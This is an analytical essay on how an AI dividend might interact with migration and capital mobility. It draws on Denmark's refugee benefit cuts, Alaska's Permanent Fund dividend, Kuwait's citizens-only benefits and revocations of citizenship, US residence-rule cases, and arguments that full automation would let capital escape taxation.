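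Denmark also received unusually many Iraqis and Afghans before the first reform. Migration from both countries to the whole Nordic region fell sharply after 2001, so it would probably have fallen in Denmark even with full benefits. To allow for this, Adema estimated how many people would have come from each origin country if Denmark had kept its earlier share of that country's migrants to a group of European countries. For example, many more Syrians came to Denmark after the repeal, but Denmark's share of Syrian arrivals in these countries fell from 6.6% in 2011 to 2.9% in 2015.

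| Period | Arrivals | Departures | Migrants living in Denmark | Asylum applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low benefits, 2002–2011 | −34% | +17%* | −16% | −62% |
| Full benefits, 2012–2015 | +6%* | +17%* | −1%* | −23%* |
| Low benefits, 2016–2017 | −3%* | +27% | −2% | −51% |

The table gives Adema's estimates of how far actual outcomes differed from what they would have been if Denmark had kept its earlier share. An asterisk marks a difference too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In the first period, fewer arrivals clearly mattered more than extra departures. The repeal had no visible effect, and this is where Adema's results conflict most sharply with those of Agersnap and colleagues.

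Even the large fall after 2002 can't all be due to benefits. Denmark also abolished a form of protection that had accounted for more than half of its refugee permits in 2001, and stopped accepting asylum applications from abroad, which had been 19% of the total. People wanting to bring a spouse to Denmark now had to provide collateral of about €7,500 and show that they hadn't recently claimed social assistance. The number of refugees' spouses admitted fell from 1,198 in the half-year before the new rules to 15 in the half-year after. Adema therefore treats the estimates as an upper limit on the effect of benefits.

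That seems right for 2002, but less so for the repeal. Sweden and Germany became more welcoming during the Syrian crisis, which could have hidden an increase due to higher Danish benefits. Adema's average is also low partly because it weights all three periods equally. The first period alone would imply an elasticity of about 0.85 for arrivals (34% ÷ 40%), while the last covers just two years, when huge numbers of asylum seekers were going to Germany. The effect on total migration is probably well below 1.3, but the Danish reforms don't provide a precise estimate. Adema's own average for asylum applications is 0.77, which is not a trivial response.

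### Who can choose where to claim

The welfare magnet hypothesis owes much to a 1999 paper about American states by the economist George Borjas. A poor family in Texas would have to leave its home and relatives to collect higher benefits in California, and for most families the difference isn't worth the move. Immigrants have already left home and can settle in any state, so a fairly small difference in benefits could determine which one they choose. Borjas found that immigrants on welfare were more concentrated in high-benefit states, especially California, than other immigrants or American-born recipients were.

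This is suggestive, but more residents qualify for benefits in a generous state, so California would have had a large share of immigrant recipients even if none of them had chosen it for its benefits. Borjas's theory also predicts that lower benefits raise the average education of new migrants, which fits the pattern Razin and Wahba found across Europe. Adema found no such change in Denmark, but the country's increasingly hostile politics may have put off educated migrants at the same time.

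Austria offers a closer test of Borjas's argument. It distributes asylum seekers across the country by quota, but people who receive protection can then live wherever they like. Benefits differ between states and between types of protection, and several states have changed them. Dellinger and Huber (2021) used these differences to study where refugees first chose to live, and found evidence that higher benefits attracted them.

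In Switzerland, by contrast, Ferwerda, Marbach and Hangartner (2024) found little sign that immigrants systematically moved to places with higher benefits, although benefits varied a lot and moving was easy. Their paper, *Do Immigrants Move to Welfare?*, used records of everyone who received social assistance from 2005 to 2015. Hangartner, quoted in Immigration Policy Lab's *Do welfare benefits determine where immigrants move?*, said that immigrants choose destinations carefully but for reasons "beyond marginal changes in welfare benefits".

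The Austrian and Swiss results can both be right. A refugee who has just received protection has to choose a home anyway, like the immigrants in Borjas's theory. Many Swiss recipients already had a home, with children in local schools and friends nearby. Most refugees in Denmark also stayed where they were. The government assigned them to municipalities and required them to remain for three years to receive benefits, but Dustmann and colleagues report that the vast majority stayed longer, whatever their job prospects there.

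Most people who move between countries have even less reason to base the decision on benefits. Many visas require a job or a place to study. Asylum seekers in Denmark couldn't claim social assistance until the authorities approved their application, which took 15 months on average around the time of the first reform. For someone who thinks approval is 50% likely, the difference between $1,300 and $750 a month is worth an expected $275 a month, starting more than a year later. The chance of being accepted and the wait for a decision could easily matter more.

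### From Danish benefits to an AI dividend

Suppose the imagined state of 10 million people has net immigration of 50,000 a year, and newcomers without work can already claim $10,000 a year. A new $5,000 dividend would raise what they can claim by 50%. With an elasticity of 1.3, net immigration would grow by 65%, or 32,500 people a year. After ten years the state would have 325,000 additional claimants. Their dividends would cost about $1.6 billion a year, a little over 3% of the $50 billion paid to the original 10 million people.

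The cost would be much smaller under Adema's estimate of how benefits affect the number of migrants living in a country. If the state already had a million migrants, a 50% increase in benefits would eventually add 7%, or 70,000 people, at a cost of $350 million a year. The earlier budget example assumed about a million newcomers. Even under the higher Danish estimate, it would take roughly thirty years for that many to arrive.

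These calculations are reassuring for a state that controls its borders as tightly as Denmark does. We can infer little from them about open borders, because Danish officials decided who could stay throughout the period, and benefits could influence only people who had some chance of getting in. If anyone could settle in the imagined state and claim at once, the dividend might attract people who currently have no chance of admission, and it would be certain and immediate, unlike Danish social assistance. An elasticity also can't be used where newcomers currently receive nothing, because any payment would be an infinite percentage increase.

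Unlike newcomers who come to work, many of the refugees who faced Start Aid had almost no other income, so the cut removed a large part of what they had to live on. The example applies the Danish elasticity to all 50,000 newcomers, so it probably exaggerates the response of those who come to work.

Governments may act as though benefits strongly affect migration, whether or not they do. Dustmann and colleagues count 176 laws on welfare for refugees and migrants that EU countries passed between 2000 and 2019. Not all of these laws reduced benefits, but Adema warns that believing benefits strongly affect migration could start a race to the bottom like the one Sinn predicted, while the number of refugees in Europe stayed much the same.

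### What lower benefits did to the families

The effect on families is easier to measure than the effect on migration. Parliament approved Start Aid less than a month before it took effect, and the people about to receive residency had already been waiting in Denmark for a long time. Whether a family got the old or new rate therefore depended largely on when an official finished its case. This let Dustmann and colleagues compare families who received residency shortly before 1 July 2002 with similar families who received it shortly after.

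The government wanted newcomers to find work faster. At first, employment in the first year rose from about 10% to 20%, and average earnings also doubled. But these gains faded quickly and were close to zero after five years. When the repeal raised benefits in 2012, employment and earnings fell in the short run, which makes it more likely that the cut had caused the initial gains.

The lasting gains depended on where the government had sent refugees. In municipalities with the highest demand for unskilled workers, the reform raised their earnings over the first five years by almost 40%. Where demand was low, their earnings did not change significantly, and those who found work tended to get unstable jobs. Benefit cuts might therefore do little to raise newcomers' earnings if AI reduced demand for the work they can do.

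Some women stopped looking for work. Denmark based benefits on a couple's joint income, so when a husband found a job, his wife could lose her benefit even if she earned nothing. A special rule made this worse for couples who got residency on different sides of the reform date. The spouse with the earlier date kept the full benefit, but the couple's total could not exceed two Start Aid payments. This typically left the other spouse, usually the wife, with $150 a month or less, so she had little to lose by skipping the language classes and job programmes that recipients had to attend. Dustmann and colleagues found that this arrangement doubled the number of women who left the labour force.

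Most families couldn't earn enough to replace the benefits they had lost. In families with children, average disposable income in the first year fell from about $1,400 a month to $800. The share below $750 a month, roughly the American poverty line, rose from close to zero to about half.

Many of the harms appeared much later, as Dustmann, Andersen and Landersø (2024), in *Intended and Unintended Consequences of Welfare Cuts for Refugees*, show.

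| Outcome | Residency just before the cut | Residency just after |
|---|---|---|
| Adults convicted of a crime committed in their first five years | 9% | 15% |
| Teenagers convicted of a crime committed in their first five years | 16% | 28% |
| Years of schooling, children who arrived aged 7–14 | 12.2 | 11.6 |
| Annual earnings of the same children 15–16 years later | $13,570 | $10,150 |

Much of the adult crime was shoplifting from supermarkets. The increase was especially noticeable among women, who otherwise committed few crimes. Teenagers committed more thefts and violent crimes. Some children left school at 16 or 17 to work, apparently to help support their families. Younger children were 24% less likely to attend preschool and later got lower marks.

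The individual estimates are imprecise; the loss in the children's adult earnings, for instance, could plausibly be anywhere from about $500 to $6,300 a year. An earlier Danish study found no effect on the school marks of children who were already of school age when they arrived. Dustmann and colleagues confirm that result, but find that marks fell among children who arrived before starting school. Schooling, crime and earnings all got worse, and chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

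The reform appeared to gain about $2,500 per family when only the parents' extra work was counted. After 15 or 16 years, it had lost about $12,000 per family once crime and the children's lower earnings were included. This calculation covers people already in Denmark, so it leaves out any money the government saved because others didn't come. Those savings could be substantial if Agersnap and colleagues are right about migration, but much smaller if Adema is right.

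A waiting period for an AI dividend need not do the same damage. Start Aid cut the money that people needed for food and rent. Newcomers who can claim ordinary social assistance while they wait for a dividend are no poorer than they were before it existed. But if the government replaced social assistance with the dividend, newcomers excluded from it could be left with even less than refugees on Start Aid.

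## Alaska and the Gulf states: dividends for residents and benefits for citizens

Since 1982 Alaska has paid almost everyone who lives there a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money. This is probably the closest existing scheme to an AI dividend. Kuwait shares its oil wealth far more generously, but only with its citizens, who make up 30% of residents. Both governments have kept newcomers from using up the money, Alaska by making them wait a fairly short time before they qualify and Kuwait by almost never letting foreigners qualify.

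### How oil becomes a dividend

Alaska owns the land under its largest oil fields, so the companies that pump oil there pay the state a royalty, typically an eighth of the oil's value. Since 1976 the state constitution has required at least a quarter of this income to go into the Alaska Permanent Fund. On a barrel worth $80, the royalty is typically $10 and the fund gets at least $2.50. Taxes on oil production go into the ordinary budget.

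The fund invests in shares, bonds and property around the world. The state can't spend the principal, but the legislature can spend the fund's accumulated earnings by a simple majority vote. The fund started with $734,000 and was worth $91.9 billion by mid-2026, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026).

A state law sets a formula for the dividend. The state adds up the fund's net income over five years, takes 21% of the total and pays out half of that. If five years of income came to $20 billion, the state would pay out $2.1 billion, or $3,500 each to 600,000 people.

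The formula is still law, but the state stopped following it in 2016. Since 2018 a different rule has capped the state's annual withdrawals from the fund, currently at 5% of the fund's average value over five earlier years. The legislature then decides how much of the withdrawal to pay out as dividends. The state withdrew $4.0 billion for the budget year that began in July 2026, according to Alaska News' *Alaska's Permanent Fund had a banner year* (2026). Nearly 600,000 people qualified for the 2026 dividend of $1,000, plus a $200 payment towards energy costs, according to Newsroom America's *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). The $1,000 dividends therefore used about 15% of the withdrawal.

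### Why this money is hard to move

The rent from oil is tied to where the oil is, so an oil company can't escape Alaska's royalty by moving its head office or its patents. It can still drill its next well in Texas. A royalty takes a share of the oil's value whether or not the well makes a profit, so companies would leave some fields undeveloped if the royalty were very high.

The fund is safer still, because the state owns the assets and doesn't need to tax anyone. If a company in the portfolio moves from California to Texas, or books its profits in Ireland, the fund still owns the same number of shares. If the company pays less tax as a result, the fund gains a little, because more is left for shareholders. A tax on owners raises less when a founder like Larry Page leaves the state, but Alaska's fund could shrink only if its investments did badly or politicians spent too much of it.

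The difficulty is building the fund. To pay everyone $5,000 a year from a 5% annual withdrawal, the imagined state of 10 million people would need a fund of $1 trillion, or $100,000 per person. Alaska's fund holds about $125,000 per resident, but building it took almost fifty years and revenue from some of the largest oil fields in North America. A public fund that held AI shares would also need a way to acquire them.

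### How politicians cut the dividend

Alaska has no state income or sales tax, and for decades oil revenue paid for most of its government. After oil prices fell in 2014, the state had a large deficit. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, which reduced the payment per person from roughly $2,050 to $1,022. The Alaska Supreme Court upheld the veto the following year, ruling that the dividend needs the legislature's approval every year, like any other spending, regardless of the formula.

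Alaska's politicians have also faced pressure to pay larger dividends. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising full dividends under the old formula. In 2022, an election year with high oil prices, the state paid a record $3,284, including an energy payment. By 2025 the dividend had fallen to $1,000, though the old formula would have paid well over $3,000.

The state government now depends heavily on the fund. The fund's $3.8 billion transfer in the year to June 2026 was about two-thirds of the state's unrestricted revenue. The fund earned a record $8.2 billion that year, but for the second year running the state moved no earnings into the protected principal to offset inflation, according to Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026). Earnings left outside the principal are easier for a future legislature to spend.

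Cutting the dividend has much the same effect as taxing every resident by the same amount. If the formula would pay $3,500 and the legislature pays $1,000, a family of four loses $10,000. That is a fifth of a $50,000 income but only 2% of a $500,000 income. Brad Keithley, who campaigns for larger dividends, makes a similar argument in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska’s response* (2026). He notes that the middle fifth of American households receive an average of about $1,300 a year from interest, dividends, rent and other property income, while the top fifth receive $10,200. Supporters of the cuts reply that the state has to find money for schools and roads. *Alaska schools set to receive $115M in war-driven oil revenue bonus* (Smith, 2026) reports that the state announced $115 million for schools from a war-driven oil windfall. The windfall totaled nearly $600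 million, enough for another $1,000 dividend.

The cuts reduced the dividend much more than newcomers plausibly could have. Alaska's population would have to triple for new claimants alone to shrink a $3,000 dividend to $1,000.

### The residence test

To receive the 2026 dividend, a person had to have been an Alaska resident for all of 2025 and intend to stay indefinitely. People who spent more than 180 days outside the state generally lost their claim unless they had an accepted reason, such as military service, medical treatment or full-time study. Children qualified too, so a family of four received $4,800 if every member was eligible.

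Because the test covers a whole calendar year, newcomers wait longer than a year for their first payment. Someone who arrived on 31 December 2025 can count 2026 as the qualifying year and should be paid in October 2027, after 21 months. Someone who arrived three days later has to count 2027 instead and would not be paid until October 2028.

### What the Supreme Court allows

Alaska originally planned to favour long-term residents much more. Its 1980 law set each adult's dividend at $50 for every year they had lived in Alaska since statehood in 1959. In the first year, a resident since 1959 would have received $1,050 and someone with one year of residence would have received $50. Ron and Patricia Zobel, who had moved to Alaska in 1978, sued.

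In *Zobel v. Williams* (1982), the US Supreme Court struck down the law by eight votes to one. Alaska argued that the scheme encouraged people to stay and rewarded them for what they had contributed. The Court replied that paying people for years they had already spent in Alaska couldn't encourage them to do anything, and that a state may not rank its citizens by how long they have lived there. The same reasoning would let a state charge newcomers more for university, or even tax them more. Alaska switched to an equal payment and sent $1,000 to everyone who had lived there for at least six months.

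Two other cases limit waiting periods for welfare. Vivian Thompson, a pregnant 19-year-old with a small child, moved from Massachusetts to Connecticut in 1966 to be near her mother. Connecticut refused her welfare because she had lived there less than a year. In *Shapiro v. Thompson* (1969), the Supreme Court held that such rules violated the right to move between states. Connecticut had defended its rule partly as a way to discourage poor people from coming, and the Court said states may not pursue that aim.

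In 1992 California tried a milder rule, which paid newcomers welfare from the start but limited it for the first year to what their previous state would have paid. A family of three from Louisiana would have received $190 a month instead of California's full $641. The Court rejected this too, in *Saenz v. Roe* (1999), because the Constitution makes people full citizens of a state as soon as they settle there. It added that Congress can't authorise states to break this rule. California expected to save about $11 million a year, and the Court noted that the state could save the same amount by cutting everyone's benefit by 72 cents a month.

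These rulings leave an American state with few options for an AI dividend.

| Rule | Likely result |
|---|---|
| People must really live in the state and intend to stay | Allowed |
| People must live there for a full calendar year before receiving a modest dividend | Probably allowed |
| People must wait a year for a dividend that replaces basic welfare | Probably struck down, under *Shapiro* |
| Newcomers receive what their previous state would have paid | Struck down, under *Saenz* |
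| The payment rises with years of residence | Struck down, under *Zobel* |
| Only people who lived there before a fixed date can ever claim | Almost certainly struck down |
| People must wait five years | Almost certainly struck down |

Alaska already uses the calendar-year rule, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether it is constitutional. A state could argue that it needs time to check who has really settled. In *Saenz* the Court also distinguished welfare, which people spend while they live in the state, from benefits they could collect and take home, such as a divorce or a cheap degree. In 1975 it had allowed Iowa to make new residents wait a year for a divorce. A cash dividend is easy to take home, so it arguably belongs with the benefits in the second group. But that argument gets weaker as the payment gets larger, because a newcomer without work might well depend on $20,000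 a year to live, but not on $1,000.

The federal government has much more freedom to limit benefits for immigrants. In 1976 the Supreme Court let Congress require five years of residence before immigrants could enroll in part of Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. A national AI dividend could therefore probably require immigrants to wait five years, and this rule would not affect Americans who moved from Ohio to California.

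### Does the dividend attract people?

The effect of Alaska's dividend on migration is hard to measure because oil affects both jobs and the money available for dividends. Everyone also became eligible at once, so researchers can't compare eligible Alaskans with similar ones who were excluded.

The dividend depends on years of investment returns, so it can rise while the local economy shrinks, which helps a little in separating its effect on migration from the economy's. Between 1985 and 1989 it more than doubled, from $404 to $873, but tens of thousands more people left Alaska than moved there, because oil prices had crashed and jobs had disappeared. The state's demographers found that more people also left than arrived in every year from 2013 to 2024, a period that includes the record payment of 2022. The dividend wasn't enough to outweigh a weak job market. It may still have kept some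 people from leaving, but we can't tell from these totals.

Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu's study of employment provides an indirect test. They compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it before 1982, and followed both until 2014. If the dividend had attracted many people who didn't want to work, or had kept them from leaving, the share of Alaskans with a job should have fallen. They found almost no change, although the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. Extra spending in local shops might have created jobs that hid a small fall.

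None of this is good evidence about a large dividend. Someone who moved to Alaska on the last day of 2025 would collect four payments in the first five years, or $4,000 at the 2026 rate without the energy payment, which hardly pays for the move. An annual dividend of $5,000 per person would give a family of four $80,000 over the same period, and a place with milder winters could offer it.

### Kuwait's citizens and everyone else

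Of Kuwait's 5.31 million residents in June 2026, 1.56 million were citizens and 3.74 million were foreigners, including more than a million Indians, according to Madhyamam's *Indians remain Kuwait’s largest expatriate community as population reaches 5.31 million*. About 80% of working Kuwaitis have government jobs, and foreigners make up 96.4% of the private workforce, according to GPA's *[Kuwait] Public-private employment divide persists* (2026). All of Kuwait's 883,000 domestic workers are foreign.

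Kuwaiti citizens receive free or cheap health care, education, housing and utilities, interest-free marriage loans and monthly food rations, according to The National's *Foreign-born women stripped of Kuwaiti citizenship to retain benefits, ministry says* (2025). Access to a well-paid government job is probably the most valuable benefit.

Kuwait can afford this partly because the number of claimants grows slowly. The IMF's *Kuwait 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026) estimates that the country's sovereign wealth fund was worth about 640% of GDP, or roughly $1 trillion, at the end of 2025. If Kuwait withdrew 5% each year, as Alaska does, it could pay each citizen about $32,000 a year. Divided among all residents, the same money would come to about $9,400 each.

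Under Kuwait's *kafala* system, a foreign worker normally needs a sponsor, usually the employer, to live in the country. Workers who lose their jobs generally have to find another sponsor or leave. Children born in Kuwait to foreign parents don't become citizens, and long residence doesn't bring a right to citizenship. Kuwait can therefore admit another 100,000 workers without giving any of them a claim on its oil. In the European Union, most of those workers would have the same claim as citizens from their first day at work.

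Gulf citizens receive so much of their benefit as government salaries that they have little reason to work for private companies. The IMF wants Kuwait to reduce the gap between public and private pay, and to raise energy prices while giving cash to vulnerable groups. An equal cash dividend would at least not require the state to create unneeded jobs for citizens.

Kuwait is not typical of the whole Gulf. GLMM's *Total population and percentage of nationals and non-nationals in GCC countries* shows that citizens are a majority in Saudi Arabia and Oman. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates don't publish the split between citizens and foreigners, but outside estimates usually put citizens at around a tenth of the population. The Emirates also compete for rich and highly skilled foreigners. They charge no personal income tax, offer "golden visas" that let people stay for up to ten years without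 an employer as sponsor, and in 2021 opened a narrow route to citizenship for selected investors and specialists. A wealthy AI founder can easily move there but will very rarely gain a share of the oil money, so the Emirates can attract other countries' taxpayers while keeping the number of claimants small.

### Numbers and rights

Martin Ruhs, a migration scholar, argues in *The Price of Rights* (2013) that rich countries face a trade-off between how many low-skilled migrants they admit and how many rights they give them. Some rights cost employers or taxpayers money, so a government that has to grant all of them will admit fewer people. Ruhs compared more than 100 labour migration programmes in 46 countries and scored each for openness and the legal rights it gave migrants. More open programmes tended to restrict more rights, particularly social rights such as access to benefits. The Gulf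 states were at one end, with many migrants and few rights, and the Nordic countries were closer to the other.

Ruhs sees this as a moral problem for people who care about migrants. A Nepali worker in Kuwait may earn several times what he would at home. If Kuwait had to treat him as a citizen, it would probably not have let him in, and he would have neither the rights nor the higher wages. But Ruhs does not defend everything the Gulf states do. He proposes that governments restrict only a few rights, such as access to welfare, and only for a few years. After that, migrants should either be allowed to stay permanently or have to leave.

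Critics object that a pattern across countries doesn't prove that giving migrants more rights reduces the number admitted. Strong trade unions might lead a country both to restrict low-skilled migration and to insist on equal treatment. In 2008, Sweden made it much easier for employers to recruit abroad while giving the recruits nearly the same rights as Swedes. Many of the rights that migrants in the Gulf lack, such as keeping their own passports or leaving an abusive employer, also cost the state almost nothing. In 2020, Qatar stopped requiring most workers to get their employer's permission to change jobs, without giving foreigners any share of its gas money.

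The best test comes from the Emirates, and its results give both sides some support. A 2011 reform let migrants whose contracts had ended change employer without the old employer's consent. Suresh Naidu, Yaw Nyarko and Shing-Yi Wang compared workers whose contracts ended just before and just after the change. The reform raised the earnings of migrants who were already there, and fewer of them left the country. But employers then wanted fewer new recruits from abroad and paid them less. Even this inexpensive right had the downside that Ruhs predicts, although it fell on people who hadn't yet arrived.

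The political philosopher Michael Walzer raised a deeper objection in *Spheres of Justice* (1983). He argued that a democracy can't keep a permanent class of workers who obey its laws but have no say in them, even if they agreed to come. Workers in debt to a recruiter may not have had much choice. Ruhs's time limit partly meets Walzer's objection, but the Gulf states have no such limit, and many foreigners have lived there for decades.

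Ruhs's argument is more convincing for an AI dividend than for most labour rights, because an extra claimant reduces each citizen's dividend and a safe workplace for a migrant does not. If the imagined state paid only its citizens, it could admit a million workers and the dividend would stay at $5,000, or even rise with the workers' taxes. Voters would probably accept many more workers under this rule. A waiting period of several years would keep some of that advantage and still let migrants qualify eventually.

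### Kuwait withdraws citizenship

Since March 2024 Kuwait has also been revoking people's citizenship. The campaign sped up after the emir, Sheikh Meshal al-Ahmad al-Sabah, dissolved parliament that May and suspended parts of the constitution.

The best count of citizenship withdrawals in Kuwait comes from the Newsroom Initiative, an independent group that tracks decrees in the official gazette. It had found 71,059 by 15 April 2026, or 4.6% of all citizens, according to New Lines Magazine's *Kuwait Is Stripping Its People of Citizenship at an Unprecedented Rate*. The interior minister gave a lower figure, close to 50,000, in August 2025. After the April count, the government announced more than 2,000 cases in June 2026 (The National, *Kuwait revokes citizenship of more than 2,000 people in latest crackdown*, 2026), at least 415 in October (Al-Monitor, *Kuwait strips 415 more of citizenship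 as crackdown continues*, 2026) and 33 in early December (Arab Times, *Kuwait Revokes Citizenship of 33 Individuals*, 2026). The total is therefore probably above 73,000.

Much larger estimates are less reliable. An anonymous Kuwaiti academic told New Lines Magazine that 250,000 to 300,000 people could be affected once children and grandchildren are included, but population statistics don't show a loss of that size so far. In 2025 there were 33,016 births and 4,283 deaths among Kuwaiti citizens, so their number should have grown by about 28,700. It fell by about 5,000, according to The Times Kuwait's *Kuwait records rise in population, with surge in expat numbers*. The gap of almost 34,000 fits withdrawals in the tens of thousands, though the statistics may not yet include all the relatives.

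Most of the people who lost their citizenship had acquired it legally, although the government says it is removing people who forged documents or secretly held a second nationality. The largest group, 31,703 by the Newsroom Initiative's count, were foreign-born women who had married Kuwaiti men. Many of these women had given up their original nationality to become Kuwaiti. Others had a Kuwaiti mother and a foreign father, or had received citizenship for services to the country, among them a well-known singer and a goalkeeper from Kuwait's 1982 World Cup team.

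### Was the aim to have fewer claimants?

Some of the evidence supports this. Kuwait's interior minister said in February 2026 that a new citizenship law was needed partly to prevent abuse of welfare benefits (Sergie, 2026, *Kuwait plans new citizenship law following crackdown*). Salaries and subsidies take up 80% of the state budget, which has been in deficit for much of the past decade. Officials emphasised in a television interview that one group of forgers had cost the state nearly 400,000 dinars (about $1.3 million) a year, according to Arab Times' *Falsified Kuwaiti Citizenship Costs Kuwait Millions* (2024). People who lose citizenship for fraud have to repay the benefits they received. In Jadaliyya's *Denaturalization in Kuwait*, the scholar Claire Beaugrand thinks the authorities probably expected to save money.

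A government that mainly wanted to save money would be unlikely to start with the wives, the largest group, and then promise to keep paying them. In August 2025 the government promised that women who regularised their status would keep all their benefits. In Arab Times' *Kuwait prepares to enact new citizenship law* (2026), the minister said that more than 60% of the women had regained their original nationality and that those who did so kept all their rights. Some women are evidently still worse off. One told New Lines Magazine that she feared she couldn't pay her rent without her state allowance.

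The possible savings are also modest. Without the wives, the Newsroom Initiative's count is about 39,000 people, or 2.5% of citizens. Government spending is about half of GDP. If 80% of it went to citizens, and these people each lost a full average share, Kuwait would save about 1% of GDP a year. Before the war with Iran disrupted oil exports, the IMF expected the central government's deficit to reach 8.7% of GDP in the 2025–26 budget year.

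Politics explains the choice of targets better than saving money does. In his first speech to parliament, four days after taking office, the emir complained about changes to "Kuwaiti identity". Many naturalised families are Bedouin, and Bedouin members had become the core of the parliamentary opposition. A change in the law has also taken the vote from naturalised citizens and their descendants. When an interviewer suggested that the campaign might reduce the number of Kuwaitis, the minister answered, "Let the population be whatever it will", as long as it consisted of native Kuwaitis. Beaugrand describes the campaign as an attempt to reduce the number of citizens for political and security reasons. Saving money looks like an aim in the forgery cases, but a welcome side effect in most of the others.

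Under a citizens-only AI dividend, the remaining citizens gain when others lose their citizenship, whatever the government's motive for withdrawing it. If the imagined state removed 5% of its 10 million claimants, everyone else's dividend would rise from $5,000 to about $5,263. When Alaska tried to favour longer-term residents, the Zobels challenged the state in court and won. Kuwait's nationality law gives people no clear way to challenge the withdrawal of their citizenship in court, and the government's own committee hears their appeals.

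## How full automation would change both kinds of movement

All measurements of mobility have come from economies that run on human work. Companies go where they can hire, owners tend to live near their companies, and most migrants move for a job. If machines did most of the work, the semi-elasticity of 10 for wealth taxes and the Danish estimates for welfare migration could both be badly wrong.

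The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay, that full automation would make capital much harder to tax. They define full automation as a state in which machines can make every good and service, or a close substitute, and capital is plentiful. People might still work, but production wouldn't need them. They don't predict when this will happen. They expect capital's share of income, historically 20–40% in rich countries, to approach 100%, so a government would have little to redistribute except the income and wealth of capital owners. They also think the tax rate on capital that raises the most money would be lower than it is today.

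### Three reasons capital would move faster

Their first reason is that owners can move capital without moving any equipment, by building the next machine somewhere else. Suppose an investor has $100 million of machines in each of two countries. One country raises its tax, and from then on the investor puts all new money, including the profits from both countries, into the other. If *r* is the yearly return after the cost of wear and *d* is the share of the machines' value lost each year, then after *n* years

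capital in the low-tax country ÷ capital in the high-tax country = 2 × ((1 + *r*) ÷ (1 − *d*))ⁿ − 1

| Return | Yearly loss of value | Time until the low-tax country has twice as much |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | A little over 8 years |
| 5% | 10% | About 2½ years |
| 5% | 30% | 1 year |
| 100% | None | About 7 months |

Trammell and Patel put the time at around a decade for the top row and at most a year for the bottom row. They also expect machines to lose value faster as technology improves. They cite an estimate of 30% a year for graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, against an old rule of thumb of 5–10% for capital in general. The third row therefore doesn't depend on automation. An owner of AI chips who wanted to leave a high-tax country could already do so within a few years, although the buildings and power lines around the chips last much longer.

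In the bottom row, the high-tax country keeps its original $100 million of machines, so it collects as much tax as before while the rest of the world grows. If the machines lose 30% of their value each year, about half its tax base is gone in two years, and a government that had promised a fixed dividend would be in much more trouble. Both cases assume that the investor redirects everything in response to any tax difference, but nobody would do that if the high-tax country had better power supplies or safer courts.

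The second reason is that a factory today needs workers, often skilled ones, and most places don't have enough of them. Trammell and Patel think that without this constraint, robot factories could go almost anywhere, including places where nobody lives.

Finally, they suggest that a lot of capital could operate in international waters or in space, outside any country's jurisdiction. But a ship on the high seas is under the law of the country whose flag it flies, and a satellite is under the law of the country that registered it. Owners would still be subject to some country's law, though they could choose the country, much as shipowners already do when they register ships in Panama.

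These arguments are all about where the machines are, so the threat they describe is to source-based taxes. An American citizen who owns a robot factory in the Gulf still owes American tax on the dividends. *And yet it moves* similarly disputes the usual view that capital is more mobile than labour, arguing that individual American taxpayers can do little to avoid tax by moving their capital overseas. A company can do more, because it can keep the profit abroad and pay no dividend.

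*The Mirage of Mobile Capital* (2023) argues that the growing importance of intangibles, such as software and know-how, makes multinationals' capital less mobile. That may be true while know-how depends on particular teams of people, but the argument would be weaker if the know-how were in an AI model that could run in any data centre.

### Could a tax haven outgrow everyone else?

Tax havens are easy to threaten today because their real economies are small. In its 2010 law on foreign bank accounts, the United States threatened banks with a 30% tax on payments from American sources, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. Trammell and Patel think this kind of pressure might stop working, since a haven with few people could have an enormous economy if machines did the work.

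Suppose a haven has 1% of the world's capital and all investors send their new money there. With a return of 5% and no loss of value, the haven needs about 14 years to reach half of the world's capital. With a return of 100%, it has more than half after one year. Governments took about three years to start applying the minimum tax they agreed on in 2021, so with a 100% return the haven would be too big to punish before governments had finished drafting the rules. Trammell and Patel add that it might become a military threat to those governments.

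They cite Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) for the claim that one country could outgrow all the others combined. The article is about a country that leads in AI, not a tax haven. It assumes that growth speeds up as an economy gets bigger, so a large economy pulls away from small ones. But countries that trade with each other grow more like a single economy, so the leader has to start with more than half of world output, alone or with allies. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought thinks its lead in AI could take it past half, and concludes that it could then outgrow the rest only by making a determined effort to stop others from copying its technology. A haven that depends on foreign investment starts far below half and has to import the technology.

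In the LessWrong comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, a commenter who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario argued that even a country as small as Israel might outgrow everyone else if it had a six-month lead in an AI-driven research boom and faced no war or trade embargo. The article's author replied that companies such as ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, would have strong bargaining power, and that governments could tax whatever foreign AI companies produced in their territory. Low taxes wouldn't give a tax haven a six-month lead, and the countries losing their tax base to it would have a reason to impose an embargo.

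A haven full of foreign-owned robots would be dangerous to its neighbours only if its government could take control of the robots. But that risk would give investors good reason to keep their robots elsewhere.

### What still ties machines to a place

Electricity and land would limit the smallest havens first. Suppose solar farms produce an average of 10 watts per square metre. Covering all 53 square kilometres of Bermuda in panels would then power about half a gigawatt of data centres. A country that started with one gigawatt of data centres and doubled that every year would need about 1,000 gigawatts after ten years, and the solar farms to supply it would take up more land than the whole of Ireland. The country could import fuel instead, but other countries could refuse to sell it.

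Trammell and Patel expect natural resources to matter little for a long time, because their owners receive only about 5% of the world's income and that share shows few signs of rising. This is less certain in a Coefficient Giving technical note, where the size of any AI boom depends partly on whether land, energy or materials run short. Even if Trammell and Patel are right about the world as a whole, a shortage of land would still limit an island with no room for another power station.

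Larger countries with deserts and energy are more plausible havens. Trammell and Patel point out that American firms are building data centres in the United Arab Emirates and other Gulf states for the oil rather than the workers. The Emirates also charge no personal income tax. But the Gulf states are vulnerable to attack. The war with Iran disrupted Kuwait's oil exports, and a data centre is a large target that can't move. Owners with most of their wealth in one small state would want a powerful ally to protect it, and the ally could ask for concessions in return, such as tax information.

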